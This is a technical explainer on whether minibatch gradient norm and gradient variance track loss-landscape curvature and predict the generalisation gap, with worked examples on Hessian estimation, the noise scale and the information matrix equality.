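# Gradient norm and gradient variance as measures of loss-landscape sharpness and predictors of the generalisation gap

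## Background: generalisation, sharpness and the cost of measuring curvature

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient used to train a model, and the gradient variance measures how much that gradient changes from one batch of training data to the next. Both take little compute to obtain, so researchers use them as stand-ins for the sharpness of the loss landscape, meaning how steeply the loss rises when the model's parameters change a little. This relies on a mathematical link between first and second derivatives that holds only under certain conditions. Researchers also use them to predict the generalisation gap, meaning how much worse the model does on new data than on its training data. Whether they predict it well has to be tested by experiment, and where they do, sharpness may not be the reason.

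### Loss, gap and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. There are p of them, and together they form a vector w. For each example i, a loss ℓᵢ(w) measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer. The training loss is the average over the n training examples,

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w),

and the population loss is the average over the whole distribution from which the examples came. Nobody has access to the whole distribution, so researchers estimate the population loss on test examples that played no part in training. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, define the generalisation gap as population loss minus training loss, and estimate it by test loss minus training loss. Other studies subtract error rates instead of losses. A network with a training loss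 of 0.05 and a test loss of 0.40 has a gap of 0.35. A small gap does not by itself make a good model: a network that guesses at random does equally badly on both sets, and its gap is close to zero.

Training lowers L by following its gradient ∇L(w), the vector of p first derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, obtains all p derivatives from one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. Doing so for every training example before each step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore draws a random batch B of b examples, averages their gradients, and takes a step the other way:

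w_new = w − η · (1/b) Σ_{i in B} ∇ℓᵢ(w).

The learning rate η sets the step length, and b is the batch size. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 as the typical range for b. The minibatch gradient equals the full-batch gradient on average, with a random error that shrinks as b grows.

### Curvature and three measures of sharpness

The Hessian H is the p-by-p matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It appears in the expansion of the loss around w. For a small change of parameters δ,

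L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

At a minimum the gradient is zero and only the curvature term remains.

*How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations* (Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra, 2024) gives a two-parameter example, f(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)². One can read it as the squared error of a network with two weights in sequence, whose input is 1 and whose output should be 1. Its gradient is 2(w₁w₂ − 1) times the vector (w₂, w₁). Its Hessian has diagonal entries 2w₂² and 2w₁² and off-diagonal entries 4w₁w₂ − 2. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, so the minima form a curve. The Hessian's trace, 2(w₁² + w₂²), is smallest on that curve at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which makes those the flattest minima. The point (4, ¼) is a much sharper minimum, even though it gives the same output, so sharpness depends partly on how the weights express a function.

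Three measures of sharpness are in common use. The first is the trace of H, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues, the curvatures along p perpendicular directions. The second is the top eigenvalue, λ_max, the largest of these curvatures. The third is the largest increase in loss that any parameter change within a small radius ρ can produce. In the quadratic approximation at a minimum, this increase is ½ρ²λ_max, so the top eigenvalue measures worst-case sensitivity. The trace measures average sensitivity, because random changes with variance σ² in each parameter raise the loss by ½σ² tr(H) on average in the same approximation.

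| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (4, ¼) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of H | 4 | 32.1 |
| Top eigenvalue of H | 4 | 32.1 |
| Largest loss increase within radius 0.1 | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |

The first two rows agree only because the example is small. Moving along the curve of minima leaves the loss unchanged, so one of the two eigenvalues is zero and the trace equals the top eigenvalue. In a large network the two measures can rank solutions in opposite orders. A minimum with a thousand directions of curvature 1 has a larger trace than a minimum with a single direction of curvature 100, but a much smaller top eigenvalue. Ahn et al. prefer the trace because the top eigenvalue had only a limited correlation with generalisation in experiments by Kaur et al. and Andriushchenko et al.

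The radius over which sharpness is measured can matter more than the choice between trace and eigenvalue. Cheng and colleagues trained many networks with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They took pairs in which one network had both lower sharpness and smaller weights, and counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. For a ResNet18 image classifier without normalisation layers, this happened in 49.5% of pairs when they measured sharpness by the Hessian trace, about the rate expected by chance, and in 3.4% when they used the average loss increase under large random perturbations. Both measures scale each parameter by its own magnitude. Derivatives at a single point can evidently miss what the loss does some distance away, and a gradient is also a derivative at a single point.

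### Why flat minima might generalise

The usual argument compares the training loss with the population loss, which has roughly the same shape but is shifted slightly because the training examples are only a sample. A network at a minimum of the training loss is therefore slightly away from the corresponding minimum of the population loss. This raises its population loss by almost nothing if the valley is wide, but by a lot if it is narrow. In the two-weight example, if the population loss were the training loss shifted by 0.1 in the steepest direction, it would be about 0.02 at (1, 1) and about 0.16 at (4, ¼).

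A related argument is that models at flat minima take fewer bits to describe. Keskar and colleagues, who attribute the idea of a flat minimum to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), note that one can write down the parameters of such a minimum with low precision and lose little. On the minimum-description-length view of statistics, models with shorter descriptions generalise better.

The picture of two curves is plausible but incomplete, because it relies on the assumptions that the two losses have the same shape and that the displacement is about as large at a sharp minimum as at a flat one. Curvature determines only how much a given displacement raises the loss. The size of the displacement depends on the data, particularly on how much the training sample differs from the population.

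Keskar and colleagues ran an influential experiment on batch size. Practitioners wanted large batches because many processors can share the work, but had noticed that the resulting models did worse on test data. The team trained six networks on handwritten digits, speech and small photographs. They trained each network five times with batches of 256 and five times with batches of 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. Training accuracy was nearly the same with both batch sizes, at 98% or more. Test accuracy was lower with the large batches for all six networks, falling from 89.2% to 87.3% for a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) and from 63.1% to 57.8% for a similar network on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). They called this drop the "generalization gap", which is a different quantity from test loss minus training loss.

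"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" measures sharpness by searching a small box around each solution for the highest loss and expressing the increase as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution. It uses this measure because computing the Hessian's eigenvalues was considered to take too much computation. For the deep CIFAR-10 network, sharpness averaged 8.7 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. The paper attributes this difference to the noise in small-batch gradients, which pushes the parameters out of narrow valleys until they settle in a wide one, whereas large-batch gradients have too little noise for the parameters to escape.

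That is a correlation across two training regimes, and some of the paper's own results do not fit it well. With heavy data augmentation (random shifts, rotations and reflections of the images), large-batch training of the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3% test accuracy, about the same as the 89.8% of small-batch training, but its solutions still had a sharpness of 469.

A year later, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that large-batch training lowers test accuracy because it makes fewer updates in the same number of passes over the data, not because of batch size itself. They lengthened the schedule so that large-batch training made as many updates as small-batch training, raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, and changed how the normalisation layers compute their statistics. The drop in test accuracy disappeared.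 Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but this was apparently not long enough, since Hoffer and colleagues found that further training at the initial high learning rate improved the final model even after validation error had levelled off. Their result is consistent with flatness mattering, and in their informal account it does, with wide minima taking many steps to reach.

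Evidence since then on flatness and generalisation seems mixed, as Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. Ahn and colleagues cite the success of sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks parameters surrounded by a region of low loss. They also cite experiments by Liu and others in which the Hessian trace of a language model indicated its later performance better than its pretraining loss did. But Cheng and colleagues insist that a quantity can be useful to penalise during training without ranking finished models reliably. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, found a case where the ranking fails. Removing the batch-normalisation layers from a 20-layer residual network lowered its Hessian trace, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 92.0% to 87.3%. In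 a 32-layer version, the same change raised the trace and lowered accuracy far more, as the flat-minimum view would predict.

### What curvature costs

The loss of a network with p parameters has p² second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix. For a million parameters that is 10¹² numbers, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and for seven billion parameters it is about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Calculating all the eigenvalues of the Hessian exactly takes time proportional to p³.

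No one needs the whole matrix, however, to learn its trace or its top eigenvalue. It is enough to multiply H by chosen vectors, and Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, showed how to do that without forming H. The starting point is that the Hessian governs how the gradient changes. For a vector v and a small number r,

∇L(w + rv) = ∇L(w) + r Hv + terms of order r².

Subtracting the gradient at w from the gradient at w + rv and dividing by r approximates the Hessian-vector product Hv. When r is small, the two gradients are nearly identical, so the result is sensitive to rounding error. Pearlmutter instead differentiated the equations of backpropagation with respect to r, at r = 0. This gives Hv exactly and takes about as much computation as a gradient, with time and memory proportional to p rather than p². Modern software gets the same result by computing the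 gradient, taking its dot product with a fixed v, and differentiating the resulting number with respect to w.

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace of H from random probes. Each probe is a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the method computes vᵀHv. This multiplies each diagonal entry of H by (±1)² = 1, while the other entries get random signs and cancel on average, so the expected value of vᵀHv is exactly tr(H). At the point (1, 1) of the two-weight example, all four entries of H are 2. The probe (1, 1) gives 8 and the probe (1, −1) gives 0, for an average of 4, the true trace. The method needs many probes because a single one can be far off, as both are here.

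Power iteration is the standard way to estimate the top eigenvalue, λ_max. It starts from a random vector v, then repeatedly multiplies v by H and rescales the result to length one. Each multiplication stretches the component along the direction of largest curvature more than the others, until that direction dominates and vᵀHv approximates λ_max. Strictly, the method finds the eigenvalue of largest absolute value, which near a minimum is normally λ_max. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) applies both techniques to Transformers and uses one fixed set of minibatches for every probe, so that each model's sharpness is measured on the same inputs.

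Yao and colleagues call it an incorrect belief that Hessian calculations are infeasible for large networks, and they have a point for a single Hessian-vector product. Dagréou and colleagues timed these products on three standard architectures in a 2024 post for ICLR Blogposts. In the JAX library, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long for two of the architectures, and they tentatively attributed the extra time to immature software. But a trace estimate requires many products. With 100 probes, even on one minibatch, it takes as long as 200 to 300 gradients at the JAX rate.

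Curvature is even harder to measure in large language models. Kalra and colleagues report that iterative eigenvalue solvers can need hundreds of iterations and sometimes fail to converge, and that fast attention routines such as Flash Attention typically come without second derivatives, so Hessian-vector products are often unavailable in the code that trains these models. As a result, most studies of sharpness have used models with around 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues instead find the smallest learning rate η_c at which the next update would raise the loss, and use 2/η_c as the sharpness. For plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, this equals gᵀHg / gᵀg, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. It is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it cannot exceed λ_max. The search takes five or six forward passes, and the team applied it to a language model with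 7 billion parameters. However, it measures curvature only along the direction of the update.

Gradient statistics take even less computation. SGD already computes a minibatch gradient at every step, and its squared norm takes only p multiplications and a sum. The variance across batches takes more, because it requires several minibatch gradients at the same parameter setting, but each is an ordinary gradient computation that any training code can perform.

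In the two-weight example the gradient is zero at both (1, 1) and (4, ¼), although the curvature differs eightfold, so the norm of the full-batch gradient at a minimum carries no information about sharpness. Minibatch gradients are different because, with real data, the gradients of individual examples usually remain nonzero where their average is zero. Their size may reflect the curvature of the loss, differences among the examples' gradients, or both. A statistic built from them could track curvature closely and still predict the generalisation gap badly, or predict the gap well for reasons unrelated to curvature, so how well it measures curvature and how well it predicts the gap are separate questions.

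## What the minibatch gradient norm and gradient variance measure

The norm of a minibatch gradient depends on both the slope of the training loss at the current parameters and how much the gradient varies between training examples. A short calculation separates these two contributions.

### The identity

Write gᵢ for the gradient of the loss on example i, g for the average of all n of them (the full-batch gradient), and g_B for the average over a random batch of b examples. The gradient covariance is the p-by-p matrix

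S = (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − g)(gᵢ − g)ᵀ.

The diagonal of the gradient covariance matrix S holds the variance of each gradient component. The sum of these variances, the trace tr(S), is the gradient variance. It equals the mean squared distance between an example's gradient and the full-batch gradient.

Splitting g_B into g and the error g_B − g gives

‖g_B‖² = ‖g‖² + 2g·(g_B − g) + ‖g_B − g‖².

The error averages to zero over random batches, so the middle term drops out of the expected value. The error is itself the average of b deviations gᵢ − g. If the draws are independent, products of different deviations average to zero, which leaves b squared deviations with mean tr(S), divided by b². The result is

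E‖g_B‖² = ‖g‖² + tr(S)/b.

*On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same argument to show that the full covariance matrix of the minibatch gradient is S/b.

Most training code shuffles the data and uses each example once per pass, so the examples in a batch are not drawn independently. Because the gradient deviations of all n examples from the mean sum to zero, the inner product of two different deviations averages −tr(S)/(n − 1) instead of zero. The factor 1/b becomes (n − b)/(b(n − 1)), which is zero when the batch is the whole training set. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, this reduces the factor by about 0.25%.

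A model with one parameter w and four examples illustrates the identity. Let the loss on example i be ½(w − xᵢ)², with x equal to −3, 1, 1 and 1. At w = 0 the per-example gradients are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is zero, so w = 0 is the minimum, and S = (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. There are six possible minibatches of two different examples. The three that include the first example have gradient 1 and the other three have gradient −1, so the mean squared norm is 1. The formula gives the same value, 3 × (4 − 2)/(2 × 3) = 1. The mean squared norm of the minibatch gradient equals its variance wherever the full-batch gradient is zero.

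### Which norm can carry curvature

Moving to w = 1 adds 1 to every gradient, giving 4, 0, 0 and 0. The slope changes but the disagreement does not.

| Quantity | At the minimum, w = 0 | At w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared full-batch norm, ‖g‖² | 0 | 1 |
| Mean squared minibatch norm, batches of two | 1 | 2 |
| Mean squared per-example norm | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient variance, tr(S) | 3 | 3 |

Papers use "gradient norm" for any of the first three rows, sometimes squared. The mean squared per-example norm is the trace of the uncentred second-moment matrix C, so it exceeds tr(S) by ‖g‖².

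The word "sharp" also has no settled meaning. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) splits the mean squared minibatch gradient norm in the same way, for a fixed division of the training set into batches. It calls regions with a large full-batch gradient "sharp" and regions where the gradient differs between batches "non-uniform". Sharpness in this sense is steepness, which is zero at every minimum.

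Minibatch and per-example gradient norms can carry information about curvature at a minimum, but they also depend on how much the examples differ. Suppose the loss on each of four examples is ½h(w − xᵢ)², where the xᵢ have mean 0. The Hessian is h, the minimum is at w = 0, and the gradient variance there is h² times the variance of the xᵢ. If the gradient variance is 3, doubling h raises it to 12, but so does keeping h fixed and moving the xᵢ twice as far apart. The gradient variance cannot distinguish these cases unless some further condition ties the spread of the examples to the curvature, as in models whose gradient covariance equals the Hessian. If all four xᵢ were equal, every per-example gradient would be zero at the minimum, whatever the value of h.

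### Estimating the two terms

The direct method computes the gradient of each example. Storing all of them would take n × p numbers, but tr(S) is the mean squared per-example norm minus ‖g‖², so only the norm of each gradient is needed. In a layer that multiplies an input vector by a weight matrix, the weight gradient for one example is the outer product of the input and the gradient at the layer's output. Its squared norm is the product of the two vectors' squared norms, and backpropagation already uses both vectors.

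*Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (Gray, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) credits this shortcut to Goodfellow. The shortcut does not carry over directly to language models, because each example is a sequence and its gradient is a sum of such products over every position. The paper's method computes each example's weight gradient, records its squared norm, and then adds the examples' gradients together to get the ordinary gradient. Training code usually averages the loss over the batch before differentiating, which divides each example's gradient by the batch size b, so the squared norms have to be multiplied by b². With batches of 128, omitting this correction makes them too small by a factor of 16,384.

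An alternative needs no per-example gradients. McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, measure the squared norm at two batch sizes and solve the identity for its two unknowns. If N₁ is the squared norm at batch size b₁ and N₂ the squared norm at a larger size b₂, then

‖g‖² ≈ (b₂N₂ − b₁N₁)/(b₂ − b₁),

tr(S) ≈ (N₁ − N₂)/(1/b₁ − 1/b₂).

When training runs on several processors, both norms take almost no extra computation. Each processor computes a gradient on its own share of the batch, and averaging these gradients gives the gradient of the whole batch.

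The estimates are correct on average, but those from a single batch can be far from the true values. In the four-example model at w = 0, take a batch containing the gradients 3 and −1. The mean squared norm of the single gradients is 5 and the squared norm of their average is 1, so the formulas give 8 for tr(S) and −3 for ‖g‖², even though a squared norm cannot be negative. A batch containing −1 twice gives 0 for tr(S) and 1 for ‖g‖². Averaged over all sixteen possible independent draws, the estimates equal the true values, 3 and 0. Because single-batch estimates are so noisy, *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) smooths each quantity over many training steps before dividing one by the other.

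The best size for the smaller batch is b₁ = 1, which means using per-example gradient norms. Gray and colleagues simulated a case with known values and found that, for the same number of examples processed, a smaller b₁ always gave a lower standard error, while the larger batch size, b₂, made no difference.

### Choices that change the number

Two studies can report values of "gradient variance" for the same network that differ by orders of magnitude, most often because they used different batch sizes. The variance of the minibatch gradient is tr(S)/b, so increasing the batch size b from 32 to 256 divides it by eight without any change in the network. This matters in studies that compare networks trained with different batch sizes, as Keskar and colleagues did. Measuring each network at its own training batch size mixes the effect of batch size with any real difference between the networks.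 Using the same batch size for every measurement, or multiplying each variance by b, removes the problem.

Dropout sets a random subset of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so the same example gives a different gradient each time. Gradient variance measured with dropout on includes this noise as well as the variation due to the data. If dropout is turned off for the measurement, the variance is that of the network used for prediction, but the gradients are no longer the ones SGD followed.

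Batch normalisation causes a more fundamental problem because, during training, it rescales each activation using the mean and variance of the current batch. The loss on one example therefore depends on the other examples in the batch, so strictly there are no per-example gradients to average. The mean squared minibatch norm still splits into the squared length of the mean gradient and a variance, but the variance need not scale as 1/b, and the mean need not equal the full-batch gradient. The identity holds again in evaluation mode, which uses stored averages instead of batch statistics. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, avoids this problem because it works within a single example.

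Data augmentation also makes an example's gradient random, because each pass uses a different crop or reflection, and it changes the loss that training minimises. Weight decay implemented as a penalty on the squared weights adds the same vector to every example's gradient, which changes ‖g‖² but not S. At a minimum of the penalised loss, the gradient of the data loss alone is generally not zero.

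The choice of data split matters most near the end of training, when the full-batch gradient can be close to zero on the training examples but far from zero on held-out examples. The norm and the variance are then no longer interchangeable on the held-out examples. The time of measurement matters too. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of generalisation measures, lists one gradient variance that can summarise variability during training and another for the final network only.

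Finally, tr(S) is a sum over parameters, and some authors divide it by p. This doesn't change the ranking of networks of the same size, but it can reverse the ranking of a small network and a large one. Measures that divide the variance by the squared mean gradient also differ in how they combine parameters. The gradient noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues is tr(S)/‖g‖², a ratio of two sums. Nakai and colleagues divide the variance across minibatches by the squared mean for each parameter, then average the results. For two parameters that both have a variance of 1 and have mean gradients of 1 and 0.1, the ratio of sums is about 2 and the average of ratios is 50.5. Near a critical point, where the mean gradients approach zero, the average of ratios depends heavily on the small constant that Nakai and colleagues add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

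### When the norm and the variance nearly coincide

Away from a critical point, how far the two statistics agree depends on the noise scale. The ratio of the identity's variance term to the squared full-batch norm is the noise scale divided by b. When this ratio is large, the squared minibatch norm mostly measures variance. McCandlish and colleagues introduced the noise scale to predict how large a batch can usefully be, and they stress that their argument concerns optimisation, not generalisation. They expected the noise scale to grow during training, because the full-batch gradient shrinks near a minimum while tr(S) may stay roughly constant.

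Aach and colleagues measured the noise scale in more than 400 training runs. For residual networks on CIFAR-10, it reached tens of thousands of images. At a noise scale of 10,000 and a batch size of 128, the variance term is 78 times the squared full-batch norm and makes up almost 99% of the expected squared minibatch norm. In well-tuned language-model runs, the noise scale ended between half a million and a million tokens, and batches ranged up to two million tokens, so the two terms can be of similar size. They can also be similar for image-generating diffusion models, which had noise scales in the hundreds of images and batches of 64 to 1,024. The squared minibatch norm is therefore close to the variance term only when batches are small relative to the noise scale, and evidence from image classifiers does not establish that the two are close in large-scale language-model training.

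In *Optimization Variance*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with batches of 128 and found that the squared norm of the mean gradient was usually far below the mean squared norm. The curves of variance and norm over training were almost the same. However, their "gradient" is the update that the optimiser proposes for each batch, and they trained the plotted networks with Adam, which rescales each component by its recent size. The result is consistent with the noise-scale measurements, but it is not a measurement of raw gradients. They also warn that this variance is not comparable between networks of different sizes, which limits its use for predicting the generalisation gap across architectures.

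### The minibatch norm as a sharpness measure in scale-invariant networks

If the minibatch gradient norm is mostly variance, experiments are needed to show whether it follows curvature. In *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022) used this norm as their main measure of sharpness and checked it against others. In their networks, batch normalisation makes the output independent of the overall scale of the weights, but multiplying all the weights by a positive number c divides the gradient by c. Because the raw gradient norm therefore depends on an arbitrary scale, they multiplied it by the length of the weight vector, which cancels c. They also held that length fixed during training so that the learning rate had a constant effect.

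One study trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with batches of 128 and learning rates spanning many orders of magnitude. After every epoch, it averaged the unsquared minibatch gradient norms over an extra pass through the training data. At low learning rates the training loss converged towards zero. At intermediate rates it hovered well above the minimum, and at the highest rates the network did no better than guessing. Among the runs that converged, higher learning rates gave smaller minibatch norms and lower test error at any given training loss.

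The condition of equal training loss matters because the minibatch norm kept falling in these runs as the network fitted its training data more closely. Ranking finished networks by norm would therefore partly rank them by how long they had trained.

In one check, the team compares the average minibatch norm with what they call the trace of the gradient covariance. The two correlate very strongly, but their formula for the trace is the average of the squared norms, without the mean gradient subtracted. The comparison shows that the norm varies little from batch to batch, but it does not measure curvature.

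For their other, more informative check, they plotted training loss against the trace of the Fisher matrix (the second moment of gradients under labels drawn from the model's own predictions) and against the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. Both plots had the same pattern as the one for the minibatch gradient norm. The top eigenvalue comes from second derivatives, so its plot could have looked different. However, the comparison was visual, with no correlation coefficient, and covered one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with only the learning rate varied.

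Test error did not always change with the minibatch gradient norm. Kodryan and colleagues trained networks at the highest learning rate in the intermediate range, then lowered the rate. The final networks covered almost the same range of norms as networks trained at low rates from the start, but a much narrower range of test errors.

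## When gradient covariance equals the Hessian

Gradient variance can be used to measure curvature only if the covariance of the per-example gradients is related to the Hessian of the loss. By the information matrix equality, a result from classical statistics, the two are equal when the loss is a negative log-probability and the model's predicted probabilities are the true ones. Papers on neural networks often apply this result to any network near a minimum, but being near a minimum is a much weaker condition and is not enough.

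### The information matrix equality

Suppose a network with parameters w assigns probability q(y|x) to label y for input x, and let π(y|x) be the true probability. The loss on an example is ℓ = −log q(y|x). Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has this form. Squared error does too if the model predicts a normal distribution for y with mean f(x) and variance 1, because −log q is then ½(y − f(x))² plus a constant.

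Four matrices summarise the derivatives of this loss. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2020) defines H, F and C side by side because earlier work had confused them.

| Matrix | What it averages | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian H | ∇²ℓ | data |
| Second-moment matrix C | ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ | data |
| Gradient covariance S | ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ after subtracting the mean gradient | data |
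| Fisher matrix F | ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ | the model's own predictions |

The outer product ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ is the p-by-p matrix of products of pairs of gradient components. The derivation is the same whether the averages are over the population or the training set.

It starts from the fact that the predicted probabilities sum to one whatever the parameters are:

Σ_y q(y|x) = 1.

The right-hand side is constant, so differentiating once and then again gives

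Σ_y ∇q = 0 and Σ_y ∇²q = 0.

For continuous labels, the sums become integrals, and the model must be smooth enough that the integral and the derivatives can be swapped. *FIT* (2022) states this condition in its version of the proof.

The gradient of the loss on one example is ∇ℓ = −∇q/q. Differentiating this once more gives

∇²ℓ = ∇q∇qᵀ/q² − ∇²q/q = ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ − ∇²q/q.

On every single example, then, the second-derivative matrix is the outer product of the gradient minus a leftover term, ∇²q/q. Whether the leftover cancels on average depends on where the labels come from. If they come from the model, label y has weight q, which cancels the denominator and leaves Σ_y ∇²q = 0. The Fisher matrix therefore has two forms:

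F = E_model[∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ] = E_model[∇²ℓ].

This is true at every w, for good models and bad ones, because the data's labels play no part in it.

If the labels come from the data, label y has weight π instead, and the result is

H = C − R, where R = E_x Σ_y (π/q) ∇²q.

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, write the Hessian this way. At the true parameters of a well-specified model, q equals π for every input. The ratio π/q is then 1, so R vanishes and H = C. Labels from the data and labels from the model have the same distribution, so both matrices also equal F. The mean gradient is −Σ_y ∇q = 0, so subtracting it changes nothing and S equals the other three matrices.

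Econometricians use the equality to check whether a regression model is correctly specified. In Halbert White's 1982 information matrix test, they estimate both sides and take a large difference as evidence that the model is misspecified.

### Why a critical point is not enough

For any loss and any model, C = S + ggᵀ, where g is the mean gradient. At a critical point, g is zero, so C = S, but this does not imply that either matrix equals H.

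*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) first argues that the mean gradient is small enough for S to be close to C, then separately assumes that the model can reproduce the true probabilities. Other papers, such as *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (2020), combine these two steps. That paper takes the gradient covariance to be approximately proportional to the Hessian near minima, and extends this to critical points where the Hessian has negative eigenvalues. Wojtowytsch (2021), in *Stochastic gradient descent with noise of machine learning type. Part II*, objects that the approximation is less justified at general critical points.

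The two-weight loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² from the background section shows why. At w₁ = w₂ = 0 its gradient is zero and its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the point is a saddle. The gradient there would be zero for any target, so every example has zero gradient and S = 0, even though the loss curves in both directions. No covariance matrix could match this Hessian anyway, since a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

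The equality can also fail at a minimum. Let the loss be ½(x − w)², the negative log-probability of x under a normal distribution with mean w and variance 1, up to a constant, and let the data have mean 0 and variance 4. The population loss is lowest at w = 0. The second derivative is 1 for every x, so H = 1. The gradient is w − x, which at w = 0 has mean 0 and variance 4, so C = S = 4. F is 1 because it uses labels drawn from the model, which have variance 1. More data would not make C equal H. Thomas and colleagues give the same example in several dimensions, where H is always the identity matrix and C is the covariance of the data.

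The model in this example has the right mean and the wrong variance. With the correct variance of 4, the loss becomes (x − w)²/8 and the gradient (w − x)/4, so H and S are both ¼. Dividing the loss by 4 leaves the minimum in place but divides H by 4 and S by 16, so the two are equal only on the scale where the loss is a true log-probability. Zhang, Yang and Tu show more generally that the covariance grows with the square of the loss and the Hessian in proportion to it, so any constant that relates them depends on the scale of the loss.

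### When the two are proportional

In linear regression the two matrices can have the same shape without having the same size. Suppose y = xᵀw* + ε, where the noise ε has mean 0 and variance σ² and does not depend on x. With the loss ½(y − xᵀw)², the Hessian is E[xxᵀ] at every w. At the true parameters w* the gradient on one example is −εx, so

S = E[ε²xxᵀ] = σ²E[xxᵀ] = σ²H.

S and H are equal only if σ² = 1, the variance that this loss implies. For other values of σ², S still has the same eigenvectors as H and correctly ranks directions in parameter space by curvature.

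The proportionality between gradient covariance and the Hessian depends on the model having the right mean and the noise being equally large for all inputs. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, fit a straight line to data from the curve y = x + ½x² + ε, where x and ε are both standard normal. The best line has slope 1 and intercept ½, leaving a residual of ½(x² − 1) + ε. The Hessian for intercept and slope is the identity matrix, so the loss curves equally in both directions. The gradient variance, however, is 1.5 for the intercept and 3.5 for the slope. It therefore makes the slope look more than twice as sharp as the intercept, even though the noise has exactly the variance that the loss implies and the line is at its population minimum.

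High accuracy does not show that a model is well-specified. Kunstner and colleagues also fit logistic regression to datasets of 1,000 points in a plane, each split into two classes. Logistic regression is well-specified here if both classes have the same covariance. On data that met this condition, its accuracy was about 73%, and C approximated F well at the minimum. On two datasets that did not meet it, accuracy was at least 85% because the classes were easier to tell apart, but C approximated F badly.

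### A classifier with one parameter

Suppose a classifier has no input and a single parameter w. It gives label 1 the probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and the true probability of label 1 is 0.9. For a label y of 0 or 1, the gradient is q − y, and the second derivative is q(1 − q) for both labels. H and F are therefore equal at every w.

| Prediction q | H and F | C | S | Mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
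| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0981 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

At q = 0.9 the model is correct and all four matrices equal 0.09. At q = 0.99 it is overconfident. One example in ten has a gradient of 0.99, and these examples account for almost all of C, which is ten times H. The Hessian is nine times smaller than at q = 0.9, so the overconfident model looks flatter, although its population loss is higher (0.470 against 0.325). Gradient variance does not follow the curvature here because it equals the variance of the labels, 0.09, whatever the model predicts.

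The agreement between C and H at q = 0.5 is a coincidence. The gradient there is ½ or −½ depending on the label, so its square is ¼ for both labels. Kunstner and colleagues note that this happens in logistic regression whenever all the weights are zero, where they started their optimisation experiments. We would learn nothing about the model by comparing C with H or F at that point.

Whether the equality holds also depends on which examples are used to measure it. In an unlucky training sample, 99 labels out of 100 might be 1. The training loss would then reach its minimum at q = 0.99, where H, C and S measured on that sample would all equal 0.0099. On held-out examples, with the same parameters, H would still be 0.0099 but S would be 0.09, so the equality would fail.

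### Enough data, and a weaker condition

Kunstner and colleagues observe that the equality needs both a correctly specified model and enough data to recover the true parameters, though people often assume that being "near the minimum" is enough. A very flexible network might meet the first requirement, but more flexible networks need more data to meet the second.

In *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2018) need five approximations to equate the gradient covariance with the Hessian for a network in training. They replace the gradient covariance at the current parameters with the second-moment matrix there, then with the second-moment matrix at the true parameters, and then with the population Fisher matrix at the true parameters. This Fisher matrix exactly equals the population Hessian, which they replace with the training Hessian at the true parameters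 and finally with the training Hessian at the current parameters. The approximations rely on a large sample, a smooth loss and parameters that are already close to the true ones.

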